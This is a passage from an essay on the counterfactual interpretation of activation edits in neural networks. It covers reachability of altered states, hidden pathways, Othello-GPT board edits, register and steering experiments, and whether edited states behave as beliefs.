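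These results show how people understand a sentence, which is useful to anyone who has to explain an experiment to the public, but they don't show which ordering researchers should use with a probe. The order of the questions changed what people said about the device, but it cannot change what a network computes or whether one of its activations affects its answer. A backtracking answer can mislead a researcher who wants to know about that effect, even if most people would give it.

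A neural network also lacks this kind of hidden cause. People can suppose that a wire came loose between A and B because real devices have parts that nobody mentioned. In a network, researchers can inspect every number between the prompt and the belief. If the computation runs as usual, no hidden fault can explain a different belief, so they have to change the prompt or break a rule of the computation.

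## Must the altered state be one the network could reach?

Breaking a rule of the computation can put a network in a state that no prompt would produce. The three accounts disagree about whether the altered activation must be reachable, meaning that some input would produce it in the unmodified network. Backtracking requires this, because the unmodified network must compute the new activation from some prompt. Intervention does not, since researchers can set the activation to any values. On the similarity account, reachability can be a matter of degree. An ordering can treat activations as more distant the less they resemble natural ones, without excluding any.

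If an edit puts the network in a state it could not reach on its own, the layers after the edit may respond in ways unrelated to how they normally work, because they were trained only on natural activations. If researchers set the belief about the museum to "open" and the lunch recommendation changes, the change might come from a part of the network that plays no role in ordinary recommendations.

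### Mixing two natural states

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that an interchange intervention can mix two natural states into one that lies outside the natural region, even though every number in the altered activation comes from a real run. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin, and take two of them, (r, 0) at the right edge and (0, r) at the top. Combining the first coordinate of the first with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is √(r² + r²) = r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther out than the edge.

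The same thing happens with nearly every shape. A region contains all such mixtures only if any value of one coordinate can occur with any values of the others. If the region is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. The museum and café features have a covariance of 0.9, which puts most natural activations in a narrow, tilted ellipse rather than a box, so copying only the museum feature from another run can easily produce a combination that never occurs.

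Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move activations in language models. The first adds a difference of means, the second uses a sparse autoencoder (another network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned features), and the third is a version of distributed alignment search. They paired each altered activation with a natural one that the edit was supposed to imitate. They compared the two groups using earth mover's distance, which is roughly the least average distance that the points of one group must be moved to match the other. With all three methods, the altered activations were farther from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. They stress that this does not make the methods invalid.

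### A change of class through a silent unit

A small network shows how an unreachable state can mislead. It takes an activation of four numbers, x₁ to x₄, and feeds them to three units. Each unit outputs a weighted sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means class A. We can think of A as "treats the statement as true" and B as "treats it as false". Only two activations of each class occur naturally. The class-A activations average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the class-B activations average (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the steering vector from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

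| State | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

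Steering changes the class in both cases, but the first B state changes class only through unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. A researcher who looked only at the score would wrongly conclude that the steering vector had triggered the network's normal way of recognising class A.

Backtracking avoids this mistake because, starting from (0, 0, 1, 0), it allows only the two natural class-A states, and unit 3 is silent in both. The similarity account does not avoid it if closeness is Euclidean distance. Each natural class-A state is at distance 1, while the steered state is only about 0.87 away and so counts as closer. The two smallest changes that flip the class are both just over 0.5, so Euclidean distance gives no reason to prefer one to the other. One raises x₂ and activates unit 2, as in a natural state, while the other changes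 all four numbers and activates unit 3.

One possible safeguard is to move the altered activation to the nearest blend of natural class-A states. Here the blends are the points on the line between (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the one nearest the first steered state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Its score is 0, so the network no longer assigns it to class A. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the original change of class depended on leaving the natural region.

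The arithmetic doesn't support that conclusion. The point (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) is halfway between two natural class-A states, but a blend of natural states need not behave like a natural state. It is the only point on the line that scores 0. At (0.51, 0.49, 1, 0), unit 1 outputs 0.005 and the class is A again. The second steered state changes class through unit 1, as a natural state does, yet it also moves to the halfway point and loses its class. So the safeguard gives the same result whether or not a hidden pathway was responsible.

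### Harmless changes and dormant ones

Some unreachable states make no difference. In the same network, adding (2, 0, 5, −3) to any activation leaves all three units unchanged, because its contributions to each weighted sum cancel out. This change has a length of about 6.2, seven times that of the steering vector, but it does not invalidate any claim about the score.

Grant and colleagues give another case, in which later layers use only the sign of a feature. Suppose the feature is usually 5 when a second feature is high and 1 when it is low. Changing the first feature to 1 in a run where the second is high creates a combination that never otherwise occurs, but the output stays the same because both values are positive.

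Whether a change is harmless also depends on what the researcher is claiming. A change that cancels out across a whole layer still alters the individual products the layer sums, so it could mislead someone studying those products. A researcher who wants to show that the network ignores some direction has to change the activation along that direction. Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful changes from harmless ones.

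These cases are a problem for treating reachability as a matter of degree. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents tools for studying reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. One tool computes the Mahalanobis distance of each altered activation from natural ones and flags those that are far away. It then classifies a flagged activation as harmless if it changes the score little and harmful if it changes the score a lot. This is a practical way to find edits that need a closer look, but a large effect may be the correct result of the edit, and a small effect may become large in another context.

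The second possibility is what Grant and colleagues call a dormant change. They extend the small network with a number v, which represents the context, and three outputs:

- A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
- B = 0.25
- C = unit 3 + v − 1

The highest output wins, and A wins a tie with B. In the first steered state, unit 3 outputs 0.5. If v is 0, A and B are both 0.25 and C is −0.5, so the network chooses A, as the researcher intended. If v is 1, C rises to 0.5 and wins, so the edit that looks correct when v is 0 produces an unrelated answer when v is 1. In the natural class-A states, unit 3 is inactive, and C can win only if v is above 1.25.

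Finding every dormant change would require testing every context, which is impossible. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an edit moves activations from natural ones and repeating the test in varied contexts. Researchers can also check which units an edit activates, which would have revealed unit 3 in the small network immediately.

Grant and colleagues also tested a way to keep altered activations closer to natural ones. For each edit, they averaged natural activations that already had the intended values of the relevant variables, then penalised the alignment search for producing anything far from that average. In a test with artificial activations from ten classes, they trained one search only to produce the right answers and the other only to match these averages. The earth mover's distance from natural activations, measured along the meaningful features, was 0.032 with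 the first and 0.007 with the second. Accuracy was above 0.99 with both. The second search also did better when fitted on one group of classes and tested on another.

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding a small penalty of this kind to the usual training also reduced the distance without loss of accuracy. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that getting closer does not rule out an active hidden pathway. Their own example also shows that an edit could match a class's average state perfectly and still fail. The average of the small network's two class-A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network does not assign to class A.

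### Why no prompt matches a steered activation

So far, "natural" has meant similar to the activations in some sample. A stricter test is whether any prompt could produce the altered activation. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, almost surely, no prompt can produce a steered activation.

They build on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025). Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, a language model's last-token activation is an injective function of the prompt, meaning that different prompts always give different activations. The proof has three steps.

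1. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their activations is a very smooth function of the model's weights. A function of this kind (a real-analytic one) is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.
2. It is not zero for all weights, because it is possible to construct weights that give the two prompts different activations. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore keep the prompts apart with probability 1.
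3. A finite number of gradient descent steps cannot squeeze the possible weights into a set with no volume, so training preserves the result.

The proof assumes smooth activation functions, such as GELU, and step sizes between 0 and 1. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the activations of 100,000 real prompts in six models, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no two identical. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' activations was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last.

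Mishra and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the distance between a steered activation on one prompt and the natural activation on another. They prove that if the steering vector is a difference of means, this distance is zero with probability 0. There are only countably many pairs of prompts (we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on), and the chance that at least one of countably many probability-0 events happens is also 0. So almost surely no steered activation matches the natural activation on any other prompt. Someone could choose a steering vector to force a match at one token, but the activations would then almost surely differ at the next.

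The theorem places conditions on the two groups of prompts used to compute the steering vector. Each group must contain at least two prompts, the prompts must not all have the same length, and the prompts within a group must not all share the same token at any position. Mishra and colleagues consider these conditions true of all practical groups, but that seems too strong for research on truth. In a list of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", every statement starts with the same word. The theorem as stated does not cover such lists, though its conclusion may still hold for them, since the proof uses the last condition only to rule out certain coincidences.

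Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small chat models, one each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with roughly half a billion to a billion parameters. They used SIPIT, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries possible first tokens until one produces the right activation, keeps that token, and then does the same for the second. SIPIT recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but it found no match for steered activations, even at the first token, in any model or for any prompt they tested.

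They then had the algorithm accept the nearest token at each position, even if it did not match. In most cases this gave back the original prompt exactly, and with it the model's ordinary, unsteered response. So, at least for the edits they tested, replacing a steered activation with the nearest reachable one usually undoes the edit, and we cannot turn steering into backtracking this way. A backtracking test requires a prompt on which the belief is actually different, and that prompt's activation may be much farther away. However, the search considered only prompts of the same length as the original.

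### How exact does a match have to be?

The theorem is less damaging to intervention than it may appear, because an exact match is an extremely strict requirement. A number chosen at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, because the fractions are countable, but there are fractions as close to it as we like. The reachable activations are also a countable set of points in a continuous space, so almost any change will miss all of them, even one far too small to affect the output.

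Activations vary slightly with the size of the batch a server is processing. If only exact matches counted, running the same prompt on a busier server could therefore produce a state classed as unreachable. For this reason, Mishra and colleagues accepted approximate matches in their main search.

The standard also excludes most interchange interventions, including those that replace a whole activation. Suppose researchers copy the last token's activation from a source run into a base run. Only the source prompt produces that activation, by the injectivity result. But later layers also use the activations at earlier tokens, which still come from the base prompt, so no single prompt produces both unless the two prompts differ only in their last token.

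It matters more whether some prompt produces an activation *close* to the altered one, and whether the network processes the two alike. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate closeness for future work. Searching for such a prompt is hard because Llama-3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows more than 10¹⁰² possible prompts of just 20 tokens. A defender of backtracking who finds exact matching too strict also has to decide how close is close enough. Reachability then becomes a matter of degree, as it was on the similarity account, and the defender again has to choose a distance measure.

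### Boards that no game reaches

The best evidence that unreachable states can be informative comes from an early experiment on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, not the board or the rules, but its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

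Probes could recover the colour of the disc on each square from the model's activations. Li and colleagues tested whether the model used this information by changing its activations with gradient descent until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square. They then compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting both missing and wrong moves as errors. Only half of the 2,000 test boards could occur in a legal game.

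Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, repeated the experiment with a simpler edit. The first probes had to be nonlinear, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that in such cases the probe rather than the model might have computed the board. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe works almost perfectly if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. They could then change a disc by adding a fixed direction, and they could also erase one.

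| Edit | Errors per board without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change a colour, possible board | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: change a colour, impossible board | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The edits worked at least as well on impossible boards as on possible ones. Edits that erased a disc caused the fewest errors, even though they always produce an impossible board. Othello starts with four discs, every move adds one, and none ever leaves the board, so a board with a disc missing has too few discs for the number of moves played. Canby and colleagues had much less success erasing grammatical number in BERT, perhaps because English nouns always have a number, whereas Othello squares are often empty.

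The results on impossible boards suggest that unreachable states can also tell us how a network works. This is probably because the model checks each move using only a few squares. Li and colleagues found that the squares that influenced a prediction were almost always the ones that made the move legal. If the model works this way, an impossible board is a new combination of familiar parts, and the later layers can process each part as usual. In Grant and colleagues' network, by contrast, unit 3 responds to a combination of all four numbers that never occurs naturally. So the risk depends more on whether the later layers respond to the new combination itself than on whether the state is reachable.

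A defender of backtracking can object that these boards are impossible only in *legal* games. Othello-GPT accepts any list of moves, and an illegal list might lead it to represent one of these boards. But such a list would probably change more than the board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that probes on Othello-GPT's activations can distinguish illegal moves from legal ones and identify which rule a move broke. They have not yet tested whether this information affects the model's predictions. If it does, backtracking to an illegal game would mix the effect of the board with the effect of the violation, and editing the board representation directly would better isolate the board's effect.

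The experiment also needed more than a single edit. In one example, Li and colleagues changed how the model represented a disc at one layer, and the next layer changed it back because it also drew on the unedited activations from earlier moves. They therefore repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen point onwards, and editing five layers gave the best results. Editing only the deepest layers left too little computation for the model's predictions to adjust, so the predictions did not simply follow the last edit. Still, the antecedent was closer to "had the model kept representing this disc as white, whatever the earlier moves implied" than to "had it represented this disc as white at layer 4".

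The results also do not show that the board is the model's only way to find legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as first updating the board and then using it to predict moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, the correct moves sometimes appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suspect that simpler shortcuts work when few squares are empty. Editing the board late in the game still worked, with 0.112 errors on average.

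Othello-GPT's training may also have made it unusually easy to edit. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues showing that a version trained on real championship games can accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. If a model has no single state for each board, it is unclear what changing its belief about the board would involve.

Othello's rules also determine the legal moves on any arrangement of discs, even one that no game could produce, so Li and colleagues could check every prediction. Suppose instead that researchers make a language model represent a museum as open while its prompt still says that today is Monday and that the museum closes on Mondays. The model might recommend the café, point out the contradiction or ask the user to check the date, and no rule determines which answer would show that the edit had worked.

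## Does the altered state act as a belief or only push the output?

When no rule determines the right answer, researchers often count an edit as successful if the answer changes at all, but this is weak evidence that a belief has changed. Suppose a model treats a museum as closed. Researchers add a vector to its activations, and it then answers "yes" to "Is the museum open today?" The vector may have changed what the model represents about the museum, or it may only have raised the score of the word "yes".

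Asking another question can show whether the edit changed the model's belief or only raised its score for "yes". If someone asks "Is the museum closed today?", a model that believes the museum is open should answer "no", while a model with only a raised score for "yes" will probably say "yes" again. New information can also distinguish the two cases. If the user adds that the café opens only when the museum is closed, the edited belief implies that the café is closed today, but a higher score for "yes" does not.

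Let s be the original content of the state, s̃ the edited content, and m some information that arrives later. Let T(s, m) be the answer that s and m together require. An edit behaves like a change of belief if the network answers T(s̃, m) for many different values of m. An edit that only pushes the output favours the same answer whatever m is. This test is stricter than asking whether the network uses a representation, because it also specifies how the network should use it.

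Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, use the same idea to compare states. They save an activation before choosing what to ask next, then give the model many tasks, such as comparing, inverting or verifying what it has read. Two states count as equivalent only if they lead to similar answers on all the tasks. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B, one compact code shared by several tasks described the results more concisely than a separate code for each. Blocking the paths that carried this code removed about 75% of the effect they were studying, compared with 15% when they blocked comparable paths. When they tested the method on 16 small networks whose structure they knew, it identified 14 correctly but reported a shared code in one network that had none.

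### A task with a known next step

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) uses a task in which T is known exactly. A model reads a series of moves and writes down the state after each one. In one version, Q8, the eight states behave like the quaternions 1, i, j and k and their negatives, and each move multiplies the current state by i, j, −i or −j. Whether the state is 1, i, j or k, ignoring sign, depends only on which moves have occurred. The sign also depends on their order, since i × j = k but j × i = −k. A second version, D8, uses the symmetries of a square. The model sees only arbitrary symbols.

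Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out the running state. At the token that records the current sign, they then edited the activation at layer 12 and left the written token unchanged. If μ(s) is the mean activation in state s, and s̃ is the same state with the opposite sign, the edit is

h′ = h + P(μ(s̃) − μ(s)),

where P projects onto a subspace of 16 dimensions out of 3,584. This is the rank-16 edit, and Shih and colleagues call the part of the activation that it changes a register.

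Suppose the current state is k and the next move multiplies it by j. The next state should be i, because j × k = i. If the edit changes the state to −k, the next state should be −i.

| Measure | Q8 | D8 |
|---|---|---|
| Next sign agrees with the edited state | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| The same, after random edits of equal rank | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Next move changed: agreement with the new move minus agreement with the old one | 0.57 | 0.68 |
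| Conflicting continuation: agreement with the current move minus agreement with the copied run | 0.60 | 0.81 |

The random edits left the model following the original state almost every time.

The last two rows report controls that test whether the edit supplies a state or only an answer. In one, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state and changed the next move. From −k, multiplying by j gives −i, but multiplying by i gives j, so the sign should change with the move. It usually did, which a fixed push towards "minus" could not explain.

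The other control used an activation copied from a single real run that had reached the edited state. The next step in that run had led to the opposite sign from the one the current move required. If the activation had carried a ready-made answer, the model should have repeated it. Instead, the model followed the current move in 80% of cases in Q8 and 90% in D8. The single real activation worked as well as the constructed edit.

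An edit that made the model reverse whatever sign it was about to write would pass both controls. Reversing the sign before a move gives the same result as reversing it afterwards, because j × (−k) = −(j × k). The edits seem unlikely to work this way, since the plus-to-minus edit and the minus-to-plus edit add opposite vectors, and both would have to trigger the same reversal. Editing the letter as well would be a stricter test, because reversing the sign would then not be enough to give the right answer.

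Only the model trained to write the running state computed its next step from the edited value. The same edit left the original model and one trained only on final answers at chance. Probes could still read the sign perfectly at the edited token in both of those models, because the token itself records the sign. Shih and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral-7B, where agreement with the edited state reached 0.93 in Q8 and 0.94 in D8.

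In another test, the Qwen model wrote its own running states. Among runs that were correct up to the edit, the final answer followed the edited state 72% of the time in Q8 and 85% in D8. These results are weaker evidence of a belief than they seem, because once the model has written one altered state, it can read that state from the text in later steps.

### Steering towards the same answer

Steering can have similar success to the register edit without making the same change. Shih and colleagues built a steering vector for the Q8 model from the average outputs of a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. It produced the target next state on 64.3% of held-out examples. But it was about twice as long as the register edit, and its median cosine similarity to that edit was only 0.254, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. They acknowledge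 that later layers might turn the steering vector into a change in the register, or that the model might have another register.

They then tested whether steering recreates the activation a model has when it performs a task naturally. They used two models they had not fine-tuned. Qwen2.5-7B had to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten worked examples with the answers shuffled, so the examples no longer showed the task. The steering vector was supposed to restore the task.

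The reference edit replaced the last token's activation at every remaining layer with the one from an unshuffled prompt. It produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts in each model. An edit's effect is how much it raised the right answer's log-probability relative to a wrong answer's, and the table gives the effect of each of the other edits as a share of the reference edit's.

| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
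|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector at the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural activation from the unshuffled prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |

Transplanting the natural activation at one layer had less than 2% of the reference effect. The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen, a vector of the same length built for a different task worked at least as well (0.665), so the effect was hardly specific to the task. In Llama, the other task's vector had almost no effect.

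A further test examines more directly how the model uses the edit. One version of the prompt assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, and a second version reversed the assignment. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%. If the vector had represented "the correct answer", its effect should have switched labels when the assignment did. Instead, the part of its effect that depended on the assignment went slightly in the opposite direction from the one expected in both models.

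The register appeared in 7B models that had been trained to write out their states, and ordinary models may have nothing like it. The comparison with natural activations covers one task and one layer per model, and Shih and colleagues chose that layer because steering worked well there. The transplant may have failed because later layers could still read the shuffled examples at earlier tokens, much as Othello-GPT's next layer undid an edit to a single layer.

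If researchers increase the strength of a steering vector until the answer changes, they select for an effect on the output, whatever its cause. They need a separate test, such as reversing the question, to find out whether they have changed a belief.

### How much evidence a belief is worth

Two beliefs can give the same answer now and respond differently to new evidence. Suppose an observer starts with no idea how often a coin lands heads, treating every rate as equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

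(k + 1) / (n + 2).

One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give an estimate of 0.5, but one more head raises the first estimate to 0.6 and the second to only about 0.51.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the belief's content. Its weight is the number of new observations it is worth. To measure weight, they give a model evidence in which a proportion π of tosses are heads, add m new tosses with a proportion κ of heads, and fit

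new prediction = c + aπ + Sκ.

The weight is w = m × a/S. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so the weight is 64.

The steering vector was computed from the difference between the mean activations for records with 75% heads and records with 25% heads. Adding it at the last few positions of a record changed the prediction as intended in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. But after 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the change remained in Llama and 24% in Qwen, compared with 42% and 43% for real records. A neutral passage of the same length left the change in place, so the new evidence removed it.

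The same edit lasted in Qwen3.8-27B. When Li and colleagues made it at 16 positions, 40% of the change remained, compared with 29% for real records. Three quarters of this model's layers carry a running state forward instead of attending to earlier tokens. That may explain the difference, but Qwen3.8-27B was the only such model whose activations they edited.

Li and colleagues could not directly add weight to a belief either. In Qwen3.8-27B, a record of 64 tosses carried as much weight as 21 new tosses. When they copied the last activations from that record into a record of 8 tosses, the shorter record carried only as much weight as about 2 new tosses. They propose that these models keep no count of the evidence behind a belief and instead estimate its weight afresh by rereading the text. On that account, an edit can supply an answer, but the text contains no evidence for it.

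Beliefs that a model forms from real evidence don't have the right weight either. Across nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, 64 tosses carried as much weight as 20 to 53 new ones when the prompt listed them, and as much as 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote out the counts, the range was 58 to 67 in either format. A steered state can therefore fall short of ideal reasoning and still be as much of a belief as the model's other states, so it is fairer to compare it with how the same model responds to real evidence.

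This also complicates backtracking. A model can give the same estimate whether it sees a list of tosses or a summary of them, yet in five of the six models that Li and colleagues ran locally, 16 new tosses moved the two estimates by different amounts. So the question of what the model would have done if it had estimated 0.55 may have no single answer, even if we consider only natural prompts.

Steering at every token can look more like a change of belief. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B's answers follow an S-shaped curve as its prompt contains more examples, and steering shifts the curve. The paper explains the shift as a change in the model's belief state, which the examples then add to. According to Li and colleagues, steering in the paper's formula adds a constant to the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).

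An ideal observer's prior belief has exactly this effect:

log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before it + contribution of the evidence.

But raising the score of one answer by a fixed amount also adds a constant to its log-odds. The shifted curve therefore fits both a changed belief and a push on the output. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to reverse the question or change what the evidence implies.

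### When the belief also determines the next token

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, studied beliefs about a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can calculate the probability of each hidden state, and the list of these probabilities is the belief state η.

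They gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 such processes. Linear probes recovered the belief state from the activations with a peak R² (1 would be perfect) between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the process and model. They then edited the activations at the last ten symbols to match a different belief state. When they edited layers in the final third of the network, the next prediction shifted to the one the new belief state implied, often about as accurately as the unedited model predicted from its own belief state. Injecting an unrelated belief state did not produce the target prediction.

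The difficulty is that the belief state determines the probabilities p of the next symbol through a fixed matrix M:

p = ηM.

An edit to the belief η usually changes the next prediction p as well, and the network may only be using p. Suppose two hidden states of a process, A and B, each emit F or Q with equal probability. A then leads to a state that always emits F, and B leads to one that always emits Q. Changing the belief from A to B should leave the next prediction at 50–50 and change the one after it from F to Q. A network that represented only p would not distinguish A from B.

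Some of the edits Balcells and colleagues made left the next symbol's probabilities unchanged, yet probes could still detect the new belief in later layers. They say it is unresolved whether this extra information affects predictions beyond the current token. Together, the edits show that something in this part of the activation influences the next prediction, but they don't yet show that the network reasons from a belief about the hidden state.

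*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in small networks trained on sequences from two interacting agents. Replacing the belief about one agent closed about 98% of the gap between the network's prediction and the ideal prediction for the new belief. This test also covered only the next token, and the method did not work for every process.

### Readable beliefs that edits cannot use

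A belief can also remain decodable after it stops affecting the answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives a parallel from human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it.

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in a language model that recommends flights. The model sees which of three flights a user chose in each of four rounds, then recommends one in the fifth. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the model has to infer how much the user cares about each. One version of Gemma-2 9B learned from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and another from the users' true choices.

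To inject a belief, such as a strong preference about price, Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the activations from 500 examples with that preference. They mixed this average in equal parts with the model's own activations, across 33 tokens and eight layers. An injected preference should change the recommendation for some sets of flights and not for others. They weighted both kinds of case equally, so an edit that never changed the answer would score 0.5.

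The version trained on the Bayesian assistant scored 0.77, and the other scored 0.52. Random vectors barely changed the recommendations. These results are good evidence that the injected preference acts like a belief, because success required combining it with the flights on offer.

The edits worked best around layers 15 to 22. In the upper layers they had no effect, although probes could still read the belief there. The model may have finished using the belief by then. Editing a single token at a single layer also had no effect, which suggests that the information is spread out.

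A failed edit is also weak evidence. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a grid. They could use a probe to read how settled the model was on an action from the last 12 tokens of its reasoning. Steering those tokens towards a particular action succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering with a random vector. Replacing a small subspace with the same subspace from another run never produced the intended action, but replacing the entire 12-token state did in 20.8% of cases.

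Changing the text was much more effective than editing activations. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched in every case where its probability for the action it eventually took was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. They caution that the failed activation edits do not rule out that the model used the information. The probe also measured how settled the model was rather than which action it favoured, so there was less reason to expect edits based on it to control the action.

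### Reachability and later use

The register result needed an intervention because backtracking from k to −k would mean changing the moves, and the model would then write a different sign. Later steps could read that sign from the text, so the result would not show whether they used the edited part of the activation. Backtracking would also be misleading in the upper layers of the flight model, as it would have been in the final layers of Huang and Chang's object-counting network.

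Backtracking is still useful as a baseline. Li and colleagues could tell that the steered beliefs in the two 8B models were unusually fragile only because they had measured how real records responded to the same new tosses.

A state that the model can reach naturally does not necessarily act as a belief. The flight model's upper-layer belief occurs on ordinary prompts, but editing it in those layers has no effect. The failed transplants in Qwen and Llama are weaker evidence for this, because the earlier tokens still came from the shuffled prompt.

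A network also seems able to use an altered state like a belief even when the whole state is not reachable. In the register experiment, the edited activation represented one sign while the written token still recorded the other, and the next step used the edited sign correctly. But the edit was close to a natural change, and an activation copied from a real run worked equally well. The experiment is therefore little evidence that a network would use steering vectors dozens of times larger than any natural change in the same way.

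For the similarity account, the later-use test is a better criterion than a probe's reading. Researchers could look for the nearest state from which the network answers T(s̃, m) across many values of m. They can do this for coin tosses and quaternions because they know T. For "the museum is open", they would first have to decide which of the model's other beliefs should change too.

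## What else should change when one belief changes?

Suppose a network believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, that the tower is in France and that Rome is in Italy. If we change only the first belief, from Paris to Rome, the network's beliefs contradict each other, because the tower can't be in both Italy and France. The network could become consistent again by placing the tower in Italy, or by placing Rome in France. It might also believe that somebody moved the tower, or that Gustave Eiffel built it in Rome.

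A surgical edit changes only the state for the Eiffel Tower's city. Everything else stays the same unless the network computes it from that state. If later layers derive the country from the city, the network will now place the tower in Italy, but if it retrieves the city and country separately, it will still place the tower in France. The nearest natural state instead includes whatever usually accompanies "in Rome" on real prompts, such as Italy and Italian-speaking staff.

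Suppose the model now advises visitors to the tower to learn some Italian, and researchers want to know whether this comes from its belief about the city or the country. They have to change one belief and hold the other fixed, even though the combination makes no sense. But someone who wants to predict what the model would say if a news report changed its belief about the city has to change the related beliefs too, so that the set stays coherent. Coherence is also one of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief, so an edit that contradicts the model's related beliefs may produce a state that hardly counts as a belief.

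### A belief with a known correct value

A belief about the Eiffel Tower is connected to too many others for anyone to list everything that should change with it. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a much simpler belief in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a long list of whole numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve). The model has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities are a forecast of the next number. After about 100 numbers, the forecast closely matches the true bell curve. The belief has two parts, the mean and the standard deviation (the spread), and the correct value of each is known.

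The aim was to move the mean from 300 to 500. Sarfati and colleagues first used an ordinary steering vector at the last layer. If m₃₀₀ and m₇₀₀ are the average activations for prompts with those means, all with a spread of 100, the edit is

h′ = h + 0.5(m₇₀₀ − m₃₀₀).

This formula doesn't include the spread, yet the spread was well above 100 when the forecast's mean reached 500. The natural activations for different means lie along a curve, but the edit follows a straight line that leaves the curve. When Sarfati and colleagues instead fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for means between 300 and 700 and moved the activations along it, the mean shifted and the spread stayed close to 100.

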